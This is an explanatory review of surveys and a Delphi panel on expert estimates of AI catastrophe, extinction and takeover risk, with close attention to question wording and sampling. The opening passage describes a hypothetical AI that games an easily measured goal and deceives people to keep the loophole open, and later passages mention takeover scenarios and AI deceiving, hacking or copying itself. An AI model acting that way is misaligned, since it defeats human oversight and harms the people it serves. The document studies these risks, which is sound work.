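The influence-seeking and easily-measured-goals scenarios come from Paul Christiano's 2019 essay "What failure looks like". In *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, the blogger Scott Alexander illustrates easily measured goals with a robot policeman ordered to cut the crime rate. The robot makes it as hard as possible for people to report crimes, then deceives everyone so that nobody closes the loophole. If systems like this ran most of society, people could lose the ability to notice or correct what was going wrong. Unlike the other scenarios, the easily-measured-goals scenario is a control risk by definition, and it could happen without anyone dying.

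Each of the five scenarios received a median between 10% and 12.5%, and a category for anything else received 20%. War and misuse were therefore each rated about as high as any single takeover scenario. Together, the three scenarios in which AI goes against human wishes had a median of 50%. Means are easier to add than medians, and they were between 15% and 18% for each scenario, so the three takeover scenarios total roughly 45–54%, and war and misuse together total 30–36%.

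Takeover leads partly because it accounts for three of the five items on the list. If the survey had split war into nuclear, biological and conventional war, respondents might have given war a larger share. Sandberg and Bostrom worried about this same unpacking effect. All these figures also assume that an AI catastrophe happens, so they don't show how likely respondents thought one was.

Respondents disagreed a lot, even though the medians were similar. For each scenario, at least one respondent gave a probability of 70% or more, while 64% of respondents gave 10% or less to at least three of the scenarios. Respondents also had little confidence in their estimates, with a median rating of 2 on a scale from 0 (answers chosen at random) to 6 (as certain as the odds for a fair die). Clarke and colleagues conclude that researchers should examine the scenarios in more detail, especially the four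 that have received less attention than superintelligence. Some 69% of respondents had lowered their estimate for superintelligence since their first year in the field. They may find it just as plausible as before but now think another disaster would happen first.

### Why "other" came first

The category for other scenarios had the highest median, and a mean of 25%. Some respondents described the scenarios they had in mind, most of which had never appeared in print. Apart from superintelligence, nearly all the scenarios on the list had become prominent only in the previous four years, so researchers had reason to expect that they hadn't yet thought of everything.

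The survey team also defined an AI catastrophe very broadly, to include any existential catastrophe that people could have avoided by developing, using or governing AI differently. A reader pointed out that this would cover a nuclear war in 2050 that a well-behaved AI could have prevented if someone had built it in time. The team replied that they had meant to include such cases but should have made this clear. Another reader objected that disasters from too much AI and too little AI call for opposite policies. The team agreed that their results couldn't guide such choices, and said they had only wanted to know what people thought would go wrong.

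Some respondents noted that the scenarios overlapped. If an AI system started a war to seize power, for example, it would be hard to say which category the catastrophe belonged in. Clarke and colleagues did not plan their analysis before collecting the data, and they say they would do many things differently if they ran the survey again. They still think their main findings hold.

Another reader used the results to calculate that work on international cooperation might be only half as important as work on the hardest parts of AI alignment (making AI systems pursue what people want). The survey team doubted this, partly because better cooperation could prevent both wars and AI takeovers. The reader replied that if experts are so uncertain, that is a reason to spread efforts across several kinds of work. Both points seem fair. The poll weakens the case for ignoring war and misuse, but it can't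 determine how much more to spend on either.

### Extinction or disempowerment by 2100

In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, an invitation-only meeting, surveyed its attendees. They published the answers of the 59 who agreed to publication, but did not give a response rate. The question was "What is the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100?" The median was 25% and the mean 34%. The middle half of answers ran from 14% to 50%, and the full range from 5% to 95%. Nine respondents gave at least 70%.

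This question includes peaceful disempowerment, which the 2008 questions couldn't capture, but it merges disempowerment with extinction, so we can't tell how much of the 25% risk involves deaths. One respondent put extinction below 10% and thought most of the danger was disempowerment, which might not even make the future bad. Another wouldn't count people as disempowered as long as their considered preferences still had a major influence, even if humans as they exist today were gone. A third wondered how much control most people have over their time even now. These respondents disagreed about what the question meant as well as how likely the event was.

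The organisers also asked whether people working on existential risk should direct more or fewer resources to various problems, on a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more). Takeover by people using AI, for example to create a permanent authoritarian state, scored highest at +0.78, and 43 of the 59 wanted more or much more work on it. Efforts to improve the long-term future, rather than just prevent disaster, scored +0.51. Takeover by AI systems themselves scored −0.14.

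Respondents can give AI takeover a negative score and still consider it likely, because the question was about changes to current spending, and a large risk can already have plenty of people working on it. One respondent explicitly scored the problems by how neglected they seemed. The score also depends on when people expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the survey defined as AI that can fully automate over 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy. Those who put even odds on AGI by 2032 or earlier leaned towards more work on AI takeover, while those who expected AGI later leaned clearly towards less.

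Respondents could choose up to three fields that most needed significantly more resources. They most often chose advocacy, policy and governance, corporate advocacy, and relations between China and the United States. Only 15% chose technical AI safety research, which ranked tenth of 14.

One reader complained that the organisers had invited people who already shared a set of ideas and given them influential memos arguing for more work on takeover by people. The organisers then polled these people and presented their answers as the views of leaders in the field. The reader guessed that those invited represented about 30% of thinking on existential risk and AI safety. An organiser accepted that the meeting selected for certain beliefs, but thought the memos had less influence than the reader suggested, because attendees' votes soon decided which memos were prominent and many people had probably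 answered before reading them. The reader also found the resource question ambiguous, since people who imagined a growing budget could ask for more of everything, while those who imagined a fixed one had to make trade-offs.

### Who answers

The 2020 and 2021 polls suggest how much the results depend on who is asked and how the questions are designed. In 2020, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett asked about scenarios and also about the overall probability of an existential catastrophe due to AI. Alexander reports a median of about 10%, with individual answers ranging from 0.1% to 100%. Bensinger's 2021 median was 30% for AI systems not doing as intended. The 2020 question also covered war and misuse, so its median should have been higher than Bensinger's.

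Bensinger's poll had a larger share of MIRI staff, which explains some of the gap. They made up 5 of the 27 people who told him where they worked, but only 1 of 43 in the other poll. In Bensinger's poll, MIRI staff gave a mean answer of 80% to the intentions question, compared with 21% for OpenAI staff. After he removed MIRI staff and everyone who gave no affiliation, the median was still 26%.

The answer format may have mattered too. Bensinger let people write any number, while the 2020 survey listed options from lowest to highest, with 14 below 10% and only two above 90%. Bensinger thought this made low answers look more normal. Nobody has tested how much of the gap the format explains.

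Non-response also adds uncertainty. Of the 43 people who gave Bensinger a single figure for the intentions question, 34 put it above 10%. If everyone who didn't reply would have said 10% or less, only about 29% of the people he contacted would hold an estimate above 10%. If they would all have said more than 10%, the share would be 92%. Neither extreme is likely, but the replies alone can't rule them out.

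Self-selection also happens before anyone sends out a survey. Someone who thinks that advanced AI is a century away, or that the subject is silly, is unlikely to spend a career on it. One reader of the 2026 results added that people worried about the present harms of AI often call themselves AI ethicists and would be unlikely to attend a summit on existential security. Even a poll that every specialist answered would miss these people, but surveys of the wider AI research field reach at least some of them.

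Respondents' jobs within the field may also affect their answers. Alexander notes that those in government and policy were somewhat more worried about war and misuse, while those in technical work were more worried about AI systems with the wrong goals. He estimates the difference from a graph as about 15% versus 10%. People may know their own area's dangers best, or they may have chosen the area because those dangers already worried them.

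Alexander also concludes that most people in the field give only about a 10% chance that unaligned AI will cause human extinction. But the 10% estimate included war and misuse, as well as futures in which everyone survives but humanity falls far short of its potential. The median for extinction from unaligned AI alone might be considerably lower.

Self-selection is less of a problem for findings about disagreement. It could explain a narrow range of high estimates in a poll of people who already worry about AI, but it can't so easily explain why the summit attendees' estimates ranged from 5% to 95%, or why researchers who had spent years on AI risk disagreed about which catastrophe to expect.

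## Large surveys of AI researchers

Large surveys of AI researchers reach people whom the specialist polls miss, including those who find talk of extinction silly. In the largest series, the median researcher puts the chance that AI will cause human extinction, or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power, at 5% or 10%, depending on the question and the year. But when a different team asked AI researchers what one thing worried them most, only about 3% named an existential risk. About nine in ten of the people invited to the two teams' 2024 surveys didn't take part.

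### How AI Impacts runs its survey

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed AI researchers four times. It received responses from 352 people in 2016, 738 in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023. It ran the latest survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*.

The team invites people who have recently published at leading AI conferences or journals. They don't need an opinion about catastrophe to qualify, so invitees can range from a student with one paper on image recognition to the head of a safety team. In 2022 the team used two conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, and in 2023 it added four venues. Researchers from the new venues gave similar answers to those from the original two, so the expansion probably explains little of the change between rounds.

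In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), which covers the 2022 and 2023 rounds, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues note that their respondents are "experts in AI research, not AI forecasting". A drawback of surveying so broadly is that respondents may know little about the politics and economics that will also shape what happens.

To keep the survey short, the team gives each respondent only some of the questions. It also writes several versions of many questions and assigns them at random. The groups that see different versions should therefore be alike on average, so any large difference between their answers must come from the wording.

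Some of these differences are large. In 2023, the team asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and the combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. It asked others the same question about every *occupation*, and the 50% date was 2116. The two events sound nearly identical, and Grace and colleagues don't know what explains the 69-year gap. One possible reason is that the second group had first considered specific jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver. Even for the first event, the 50% point was 17 years away when people named a year for a given probability and 34 years away when they gave probabilities for set years.

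### The 2023 answers on extinction

Almost everyone in the 2023 round faced two questions about the worst outcomes. In the first, respondents assumed that machines would someday outperform people at every task, and divided 100% among five long-run effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Each then received one of three more direct questions:

- The general version asked for the probability of "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity.
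- The dated version asked about the same event within the next 100 years.
- The control version asked about "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" causing that outcome.

| Question | Respondents | Median | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-run effect is extremely bad | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| General version | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Dated version | 655 | 5% | 41% |
| Control version | 661 | 10% | 51% |

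The range of 37.8% to 51.4% that ÓhÉigeartaigh cites covers all four questions, and its lower end comes from the one about long-run effects. Answers to that question may be lower because respondents had to divide 100% among five outcomes. The mean answer was 9%, while *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives a mean of 16.2% for the general version.

About 68% of respondents thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but 48% of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. Of the pessimists, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good one.

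*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) also reports a 5% median for extremely bad outcomes, from the 2016 round, years before ChatGPT. In 2019, a different team put a similar question to researchers who had published at the same two conferences; 524 of 2,652 replied, and their median was 2%. Grace and colleagues also cite a 2022 survey of language-technology researchers, in which 36% found it plausible that decisions made by AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Only 327 people answered that survey, out of a target population of 6,323.

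None of these questions separates control risk from destruction risk. Like the 2026 summit poll, the three direct versions combine extinction with disempowerment. The control version specifies how the disaster happens but not whether anyone dies.

### Why the narrower event got the higher figure

The control version describes a narrower event than the general one, because AI advances could cause extinction even if people could control AI. For example, a dictator could use an obedient system to build a plague. The narrower event can't be more likely, yet its median estimate was twice as high.

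Different people answered the two versions, so no one necessarily contradicted themselves. Random assignment makes it unlikely that one group was much more pessimistic than the other, but there could have been a slight difference by chance. Comparing the two groups' answers to the question about long-run effects would show whether there was.

Most of the apparent doubling comes from round numbers. People asked for a small probability tend to write 1%, 5% or 10%, and hardly anyone writes 7%. In the general version, 47% of respondents gave at least 10%, so the middle answer fell just below that and landed on 5%. In the control version, 51% gave at least 10%, so the middle answer was 10%. A difference of four percentage points was enough to double the median because it happened to straddle the halfway mark. (Grace and colleagues write "greater than 10%" at one point and "at least" elsewhere.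 It must be "at least", since a median can't be 10% if more than half of the answers are above 10%.)

The four-point gap might be due to chance. With groups of this size, a gap at least that large would appear about one time in ten even if the wording had no effect.

The dated version also describes a narrower event than the general one, so the share of respondents giving at least 10% should be lower. It fell from 47% to 41%, a gap that large would occur by chance only about one time in a hundred. Respondents therefore gave lower answers when the question had a time limit, but not when it named a cause. Naming the cause may have raised their answers enough to offset the narrowing.

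One explanation is vividness, which is closely related to the availability heuristic that Sandberg and Bostrom suspected in their 2008 poll. "AI advances" is abstract, whereas people struggling to control a machine is a familiar story. Psychologists call it the conjunction fallacy when someone rates a detailed event as more probable than a broader event that includes it. But some respondents may have misread the control version as asking how likely extinction is if people can't control AI, and that probability could reasonably be higher.

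The published answers don't show whether respondents gave the 10% figure because the question was more vivid or because they misread it. Researchers could test for vividness by also asking about other specific causes, such as deliberate misuse, and checking whether the separate answers add up to more than the general one. They could find misreadings by asking respondents to restate the question. Until someone does this, the 10% isn't good evidence that AI researchers see loss of control as a bigger danger than AI in general, a belief that would be inconsistent because the general danger includes loss of control.

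### The December 2024 round

For the fourth round, the team wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at the six venues in 2023. It received 2,052 responses (10%) and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. These numbers and the results below come from *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article in the Hungarian business publication Portfolio.

For the general version of the question, the median answer rose from 5% to 10% and the mean from 16.2% to 18.3%. The mean of the 1,489 answers to all three direct versions was 18.2%. About 51% of respondents gave an answer of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

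The median estimate of the risk doubled in about a year, but because answers cluster at round numbers, a small shift in opinion can move the median that far. Weighting the three 2023 versions by their number of respondents gives about 47% who answered 10% or more, against 51% in 2024. If the two samples are comparable, that is a real but modest increase. The median can also stay the same when opinion shifts more. Between 2022 and 2023, the share giving at least 10% to an extremely bad long-run effect fell from 48% to 38%, a much larger change, while the median stayed at 5%. These shares are therefore a better measure of year-to-year changes in opinion than the medians.

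Respondents also expected powerful AI sooner. The date by which they saw a 50% chance of machines outdoing people at every task moved from 2047 to 2042, and the corresponding date for every occupation moved from 2116 to 2098. The results came out more than 18 months after respondents answered.

### What worries researchers most

In the summer of 2024, a team at University College London (UCL) surveyed a wider pool of researchers than AI Impacts had, including social scientists who study AI and scientists who apply it in other fields. The team gathered the names of 165,226 people who had posted AI-related papers on a preprint site since 2020, emailed 99,516 of them, chosen at random, and analysed 4,260 responses (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026, *What are AI researchers worried about?*).

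Respondents answered an open-ended question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team sorted the 3,718 replies into categories, allowing up to three for each reply. Malicious use was the most common worry (10.6%), followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%). About 3% named existential risk.

The 3% leaves out some people whose main worry was losing control. "Alignment and control" was a separate category with 4.0%, and one reply in it concerned handing over high-stakes decisions without knowing whether the AI shared people's interests. Another 3.9% named the concentration of power in a few hands, which would be a control risk if nobody could ever reverse it. Even if none of these replies overlapped, the three categories would total only about 11%, so control would still be the main worry of a minority.

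A researcher can believe that AI might end humanity and still honestly name something else as their greatest worry. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will eventually cause human extinction, and is nearly certain that fake videos will damage elections within five years. Asked what worries her most, she writes "fake videos" because that harm is nearer and more likely. A colleague with identical beliefs might write "extinction" because he cares more about how bad an event would be than how soon it might come.

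So every AI researcher could put the risk at 10% without any of them naming it. Researchers could also name a danger that worries them even though they consider it very unlikely.

AI Impacts also asked respondents how much concern various scenarios deserve over the next thirty years. In 2024, 83% thought AI making it easier to spread false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, while 46% and 43% said the same of the two scenarios about powerful AI with the wrong goals. In the same sample, half of those asked put the risk of extinction or disempowerment at 10% or more. In 2023, the scenario closest to control risk, in which AI systems with the wrong goals become powerful and reduce people's role in decisions, ranked tenth of 11 for extreme concern.

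Grace and colleagues admit they can't tell whether respondents call a scenario concerning because it would be disastrous or because it's likely. Other experts' top concerns didn't always match their severity ratings. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), experts ranked overreliance on AI eighth of 24 risks as a top concern but twentieth by severity.

### The argument over asking for probabilities

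O'Donovan and colleagues think the framing of the AI Impacts survey undermines its value. They argue that asking researchers to forecast treats them as having privileged access to the future, and that asking for the probability of extinction leaves no room for other ways of thinking about risk. They think the results show very little about how diverse or uncertain researchers' opinions are. They also point out that the organisation behind the survey focuses on existential risk.

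AI Impacts defends the result in its *FAQ* on the survey's methods, saying that it doesn't depend on a single question. Everyone who finished the survey considered outcomes like extinction in two different ways, and all four wordings produced similar answers. In 2023, the median was 5% for three of the wordings and 10% for the other.

Part of UCL's criticism seems too strong. Respondents' views in the 2023 survey varied widely, and many gave real weight to both wonderful and terrible futures. Respondents could also rate 11 different dangers and add one of their own, although only 115 added one. Grace and colleagues don't claim that anyone has special knowledge of the future. They write that experts' predictions aren't a reliable guide to the truth and are only one piece of the puzzle.

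But AI Impacts' reply doesn't address UCL's deepest worry, that respondents may not have had a probability in mind before being asked for one. All four wordings ask for the probability of something terrible, so their agreement can't show that respondents did. A researcher who has never considered the matter may write 5% because it looks like a sensible way to say "unlikely, but I can't rule it out". The many round numbers in the answers are consistent with this, though someone with a carefully considered but imprecise view would also round.

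The UCL team's conclusions go beyond their evidence too. O'Donovan and colleagues take the 3% as a corrective to AI safety's focus on long-term, speculative risks, and as a sign that researchers regard AI as a normal technology. The figure does correct the impression that AI researchers worry mainly about extinction, but it doesn't measure how likely they think extinction is, because the team didn't ask them. When asked about the overall balance, 87% said that AI's benefits outweigh or match its risks, which is also compatible with AI Impacts' results, where most respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones.

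Policymakers can use the UCL survey to learn which harms researchers would put first. They would need the AI Impacts survey to learn whether researchers dismiss the possibility of extinction, because the UCL question doesn't measure that.

### The people who didn't reply

More than a third of the people contacted for the specialist polls took part. The mass surveys had a much lower response rate but contacted many more people, which reduces only random error. If people with certain views are more likely to reply, inviting five times as many people does not reduce the bias.

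UCL's stated response rate of 7.6% is also generous, since it matches the number of people who started the survey (7,595). Of those, 5,318 finished, and the analysis used 4,260 responses, or 4.3% of those invited.

Grace and colleagues looked for participation bias in their surveys and found that most groups responded at similar rates. But they could check only characteristics they had data on, not the opinions of people who never replied. If non-respondents in the 2024 round were half as likely as respondents to put the risk at 10% or more, the share among everyone invited would be about 28% instead of 51%.

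It isn't clear which way the bias runs. People who fear AI may be more willing to answer a survey about its dangers, but *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that such surveys may include too many researchers who are optimistic about what the field can achieve. The fourth-round team thinks its sample has too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the venues it draws on. Researchers at these companies see the most advanced systems first, but they also have a financial stake in them.

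A public event at Harvard University gives some idea of how much self-selection can affect a survey. Before the event, the audience answered a question adapted from the general version. Their mean was 50.5%, more than three times the AI researchers' 16.2%, and their median fell between 40% and 60%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, which reports these results, attributes the difference partly to who chose to come. The organisers had also changed the wording slightly and offered ranges as answers, and more than two years had passed since the researchers were surveyed. Inviting every author at a conference surely attracts a less skewed group than holding a public event on existential risk, but nobody has measured by how much.

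In 2023, about 2,640 of the 2,778 respondents answered one of the three direct questions, so the extinction figures don't come from a small group who sought out the topic. Any selection bias arose earlier, when people decided whether to take the survey.

### The survey in the news in November 2026

Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported in November that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI. The survey is probably a poll by the online publication Cybernews, because the figures match.

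Cybernews polled 103 people online between 1 and 9 October. All had published or contributed to papers on AI or machine learning, including preprints, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), a Romanian news report. With a sample this small, a result of 40% would have a margin of error of nearly ten percentage points, even if Cybernews had picked the respondents at random.

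The French business magazine Alliancy reports in *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* (2026) that more than four in ten respondents gave at least a 10% chance to a catastrophe caused by AI this century. That is close to the 41% who gave at least 10% in the version of AI Impacts' 2023 question that set a time limit. But AI Impacts asked about extinction or permanent disempowerment, and a catastrophe can be much milder than either.

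Asked about AI that can improve itself, 30.4% of respondents found it very plausible that such a system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and 33.3% found it somewhat plausible. Alliancy's summary combines the two groups as "nearly two thirds." It is hard to infer a probability from estimates given in words like these. Respondents were fairly hopeful overall, with 48.5% expecting AI to have a good long-term effect on humanity and 29.1% a bad one.

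The largest group of respondents (37.9%) chose malicious use, such as cyberattacks, disinformation and biological weapons, as the main danger of the next ten years. Another 28.2% chose structural effects, including economic upheaval, weaker institutions and power concentrated in a few companies. Alignment problems ranked below both. As in the UCL survey, more people worried about what humans would do with AI than about AI escaping human control, although weaker institutions and concentrated power could also lead to gradual disempowerment.

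Nearly 40% wanted to slow development of the most powerful models and 15.7% wanted a temporary pause, which add up to the "more than half" in the headlines. A quarter preferred the current pace. This looks like a big shift from AI Impacts' 2024 round, where 34% favoured slower progress, 29% the current speed and 34% faster. In 2023, the figures were 35%, 27% and 39%.

The two surveys asked different questions, however. AI Impacts asked which speed of global AI progress over five years would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future, assuming that any change affected all projects equally. The slowest option was "much slower", which 5% chose in 2023 and 9% in 2024. Cybernews asked specifically about the most powerful models and included a pause among the options. Someone could want to pause those models and still welcome faster progress in the rest of AI.

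Wording matters as much in questions about the pace of AI development as in questions about extinction. Tech Brew (2025) reported that four in ten researchers, apparently in the UCL survey, rejected the idea that AI should be developed as quickly as possible, while 29% supported it. Those who rejected it don't necessarily want to slow down, since some may be content with the current pace.

Even so, opinion may well have shifted by October 2026. Cybernews ran its poll during an increasingly tense debate about AI safety, soon after an Anthropic researcher publicly resigned and warned that humanity might not survive the decade. But the sample, wording and date all changed, so the poll can't show how much of the difference reflects a change of opinion. AI Impacts could find out by repeating its 2024 question on pace, word for word, with researchers from the same venues.

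## Delphi panels that discuss and revise their ratings

The researchers in these surveys answered once, without seeing each other's answers. In a Delphi study, participants answer the same questions several times, and between rounds they see the group's anonymous answers and reasons and may revise their own. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the University of Queensland ran a Delphi study with 272 specialists in AI risk in late 2025, and published it in June 2026 as *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. On average, the panel gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. A disaster that cost $100 billion and killed nobody would also count as catastrophic, so these figures are not estimates of the chance of mass death.

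### How a Delphi study works

The organisers start by deciding who counts as an expert and recruiting a panel. Each member then rates the questions privately and gives reasons. The organisers remove the names and send everyone the spread of ratings along with the reasons. Members revise or keep their answers, and the cycle repeats for a fixed number of rounds, or until the answers hardly change or enough members agree. If the organisers wait for agreement, people in the minority may give in or leave just to be finished.

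Anonymity is meant to keep panelists from deferring to high-status colleagues. In an open meeting, a junior researcher may not want to contradict a famous professor, and the professor may not want to back down in front of everyone. But panelists can still see what the majority thinks, so they can still feel pressure to conform.

In an invented example, five panelists put the chance of some disaster at 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 60%. When they share their reasons, the member who said 60% learns that she was counting financial losses while the others were counting deaths, so she lowers her answer to 15%. The member who said 1% learns how many laboratories handle a certain pathogen and goes up to 5%. Both changes are improvements, but the member who said 20% might come down to 12% only because he dislikes standing out, and the one who said 5% might go up to 8% for the same reason. The answers would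 then run from 5% to 15%, with the median still at 10%, and the final ratings wouldn't show who had a good reason to move.

So convergence is weak evidence of accuracy. The five might all be relying on the same mistaken study, and discussing it would make them more confident without making them right. A panel can also converge without anyone changing their mind. If the member who said 60% had dropped out after the first round, the highest answer would have fallen to 20%. And if the disaster has never happened, researchers can't check the final ratings against an outcome.

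### Who was on the panel

Members of the MIT and Queensland panel needed at least two years in a relevant job, such as at an AI laboratory, government agency or policy institute, or at least three substantial publications on AI governance and risk. The team emailed people from its database, asked participants to nominate colleagues, approached professional networks, and let people nominate themselves through a public form. It invited 826 people from the database or on a colleague's nomination, and about a fifth of them completed the survey. The team couldn't track the completion rate for the other routes.

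That is about twice the response rate of AI Impacts' latest survey, but the panel is more like the small specialist polls because its members work on the harms of AI. The researchers acknowledge that people who volunteer for such a study may be more worried than other experts. Members also chose which of the 24 risks they knew enough about to rate, and the researchers think people may be especially concerned about their own areas. The number claiming expertise in a risk ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

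The panel members came from 37 countries, but 79% of those who gave a region were in North America or Europe. Many panel members are also among the paper's 188 co-authors, although a core team of five designed the study and analysed the results. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia funded the work and reviewed its design, but the researchers report that it had no influence on the data or the analysis.

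### What the experts rated

The 24 risks come from MIT's AI Risk Repository, which sorts 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks. The 24 range from discrimination and loss of privacy to AI systems that pursue their own goals. Some, such as weak governance or a race between developers, make other harms more likely.

For each risk, an expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm that might result between late 2025 and late 2030. The team defined every level for ten types of harm. These are three of them:

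| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 | Minor violations at most |
| Minor | Serious injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
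| Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion to over $10 trillion | Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in |

The team also calculated an average severity from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* explains that this is the sum of each level's number multiplied by its probability. If an expert gave the levels probabilities of 10%, 10%, 25%, 35% and 20%, from lowest to highest, the average would be 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.75 + 1.4 + 1.0 = 3.45.

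Experts rated every risk under two scenarios. In "business as usual", organisations and governments continue what they already do but add no further measures against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The researchers kept this description short because they worried that details, such as a percentage of national income, would anchor the answers, so each expert may have imagined different policies.

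### Three rounds

The panel gave its first ratings in September 2025. In October and November, members saw the previous round's ratings as bar charts, along with the anonymous comments and a summary of them, and could then revise their answers. The team used AI to help summarise the comments. A slanted summary could have influenced the revisions, although members could also read the comments themselves.

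Of the 272 members, 214 (79%) completed all three rounds. If those who dropped out tended to hold minority views, the final ratings would show more agreement than the original panel had, but there is no evidence either way. The paper gives only one set of ratings, so it doesn't show how far the averages moved between rounds. The team has put its data online.

The comments show that some experts changed their minds. One raised their rating of the responsibility of governments and regulators for AI that works worse for some groups of people, after deciding that market incentives had failed to fix the problem. Another, who thought false information made every kind of organisation highly vulnerable, kept their rating, writing, "It may not be consensus, but I stand by my rating". To save time, the team filled in members' earlier answers in later rounds. An unchanged rating may therefore mean that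 an expert reconsidered it and kept it, or that they clicked past it.

The researchers set no threshold for agreement on severity because they wanted to preserve the experts' uncertainty. The severity results are averages across a panel that still disagreed after three rounds, especially about how likely the worst outcomes were.

### What the panel concluded

The five risks with the highest average severity under business as usual were dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics, weapons and cyberattacks, power centralization, and false information. Their averages ranged only from 3.44 to 3.49, so their order means very little.

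With pragmatic mitigations, five of the 24 risks still had more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome, compared with 18 that had at least a 10% chance under business as usual. The chance was 12% each for dangerous capabilities, environmental harm, and weapons and cyberattacks, and 11% each for power centralization and for inequality and unemployment. None of the 24 fell below 5%. Harm to AI systems themselves didn't fit any of the ten types of harm, and the researchers warn against drawing conclusions from its rating.

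The 10% line is only a reference point, and the researchers note that a slightly different definition of the levels could move some risks across it. For false information, for example, the experts' average estimate was 12.8% under business as usual, with a 95% confidence interval of 8.9% to 18.1%. That interval shows roughly how much the average might vary with a different group of similar experts, but it doesn't account for the possibility that such experts are wrong as a group.

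These are the risks closest to control risk and destruction risk, with the panel's average chance of a catastrophic outcome:

| Risk | Closest label | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI pursuing its own goals | Control | About 17% | 9% |
| Dangerous capabilities | Both | 21.5% | 12% |
| Power centralization | Control | 18% | 11% |
| Loss of human agency | Control | Over 5% | 5–10% |
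| Weapons and cyberattacks | Destruction | 21% | 12% |

The 17% is the 9% that remained plus the 8-point reduction the researchers report. The ranges for loss of human agency are based on two findings. Every risk stayed at 5% or more with mitigations, and loss of human agency wasn't among the five risks above 10%.

The table gives little reason to rank either control risk or destruction risk above the other. Power centralization is three points below weapons and cyberattacks, but their confidence intervals overlap heavily (12.1% to 24.8% and 15.1% to 27.5%, respectively), and different experts rated the two risks. The panel was just as divided when asked for its top three concerns. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, but only 26.8% of experts chose it, and power centralization came second with 23.5%.

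The "dangerous capabilities" category fits both labels because it covers mass harm from malicious users, AI with the wrong goals and accidents. The AI could cause this harm through deception, hacking, weapons design or copying itself. The researchers placed a harm under "weapons and cyberattacks" if it required a person to use AI as a weapon. They accept that AI helping someone make a bioweapon could belong in either category.

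The other categories are also defined more loosely than control risk. Power centralization includes the unfair sharing of AI's benefits, and loss of human agency includes people becoming mentally weaker because they leave decisions to machines. Neither of these harms has to be permanent. A permanent loss of political power appears only once in the full table of harms, as "authoritarian lock-in" under democratic norms. An expert who feared peaceful disempowerment would have had to count it under democratic norms or human rights, and might reasonably have thought it would take longer than five years.

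People who commented on AI pursuing its own goals understood the risk differently. Some thought AI had no real goals, so any harm would come from human values it had absorbed. Others thought a catastrophe was unlikely but would happen fast. One expected that by 2030 AI systems could do 40 to 80 hours of engineering work on their own, enough to carry out sustained attacks on critical infrastructure.

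An average can hide this sort of division. If eight experts say 5% and two say 85%, the mean is 21%, a figure none of them gave. The researchers found more disagreement about misalignment, dangerous capabilities and power centralization than about risks with a track record, such as cybercrime, so the averages for the control risks need particular caution.

The gap between the two scenarios is also hard to interpret. With mitigations, ratings were about 10 points lower for dangerous capabilities and competitive dynamics, 9 lower for weapons and cyberattacks, and 8 lower for AI pursuing its own goals. Experts may have thought these risks were easier to reduce, or that work on them was already under way. The highest ratings also had the most room to fall, and the results don't show which explanation is right. The team didn't ask which measures would work, so the 12% figures don't estimate the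 effect of any actual policy.

### What counted as a catastrophe

A harm counted as catastrophic if it reached the top level in any one of the ten columns. MIT FutureTech, which led the study, told experts to use the highest level that applied if a risk could cause several types of harm. A cyberattack that cost $150 billion without killing anyone would therefore go in the same category as an engineered disease that killed two million people or all of humanity. Experts gave one probability for the whole category, so the 21% for weapons and cyberattacks can't be split into outcomes with and without deaths.

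Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) blurs what the experts estimated. It opens by putting the likelihood that AI will acquire dangerous weapons capabilities, or do harm on a scale that "could kill millions", at about 20%. The full definition comes further down, so a reader who stops at the first sentence will think the experts were predicting deaths. The experts' figure of 21.5% is the chance that harm from such capabilities will reach the top level, not the chance that AI will gain them. Axios also presents the five risks with the highest average severity as the five most likely to be catastrophic, although the experts rated AI pursuing its own goals, at about 17%, as much more likely to be catastrophic than false information.

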